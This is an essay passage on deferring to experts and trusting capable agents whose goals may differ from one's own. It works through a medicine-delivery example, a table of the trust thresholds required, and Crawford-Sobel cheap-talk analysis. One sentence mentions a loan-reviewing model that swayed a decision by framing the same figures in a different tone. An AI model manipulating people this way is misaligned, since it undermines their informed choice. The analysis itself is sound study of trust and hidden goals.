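Philosophers have studied a more familiar version of the same problem, which is when to adopt the opinions of someone better informed. The simplest answer is to match an expert's probabilities, so if you learn that she gives a claim a probability of 70%, you should too. This rule fails for modest experts, who are unsure whether their own opinions are the ones to trust. Suppose you learn exactly what an expert believes about everything, including that she is only 90% sure that those are her beliefs. Under the rule, you should be only 90% sure that she has those beliefs, even though you have just learned for certain that she does.

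*Deference Done Better* (2021), by Kevin Dorst and four colleagues, proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with her opinions instead of your own. They show that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to always be more accurate than yours. It also amounts to the rule that if you learn only that her estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own should be at least t. A logical inductor trusts its later self by nearly the same rule. Neither kind of deference requires knowing beforehand what the other will think.

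When you use an expert's opinions to make your own decision, she supplies the probabilities and you decide what each result is worth. If you let her decide instead, she supplies both. By Good's theorem, her extra information should lead to better choices, but "better" is measured by the goals of whoever chooses.

Consider again the drivers who want to reach the coast after the storm. Suppose the observer has a box of medicine to deliver there. He could drive it himself along route 1 and have a 60% chance of getting through. Or he could give it to Ben, who achieves whatever he is trying to do 90% of the time, or to Cara, who does so 99.9% of the time. A delivery is worth 1 point to the observer and a failure 0. But a driver might secretly want something else, such as to sell the medicine or to swap it for poison, and success at this would be worth −L points to him. If a driver with skill s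 shares his goal with probability a, handing over the box is worth

s × a − s × (1 − a) × L

This is better than the 0.6 he can expect by driving himself only if a is high enough.

| Harm if the driver achieves a different goal (L) | How likely Ben must be to share the observer's goal | How likely Cara must be to share it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 60% |
| 1 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 99.6% |

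Cara's extra skill is a reason to accept noticeably more doubt about her motives when the worst outcome is only a lost delivery, but it makes almost no difference when the possible harm is large, because it would also help her do that harm. An observer considering a very capable agent for a high-stakes task therefore gains little by learning that it is even more capable than he thought, and would do better to find out more about what it wants.

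He could instead ask Cara which routes are open and drive himself. He would then be acting on his own goal, but he would depend on her honesty. An adviser can sway a decision without lying, as the loan-reviewing model did by describing the same figures in a different tone. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed an adviser who knows more than the listener and can say anything without penalty. In their model, as the two people's interests move further apart, the listener can believe only vaguer advice, and eventually he does best to ignore it. If Cara gains whenever he takes route 7, whether or not it is open, he learns nothing when she says it is open.
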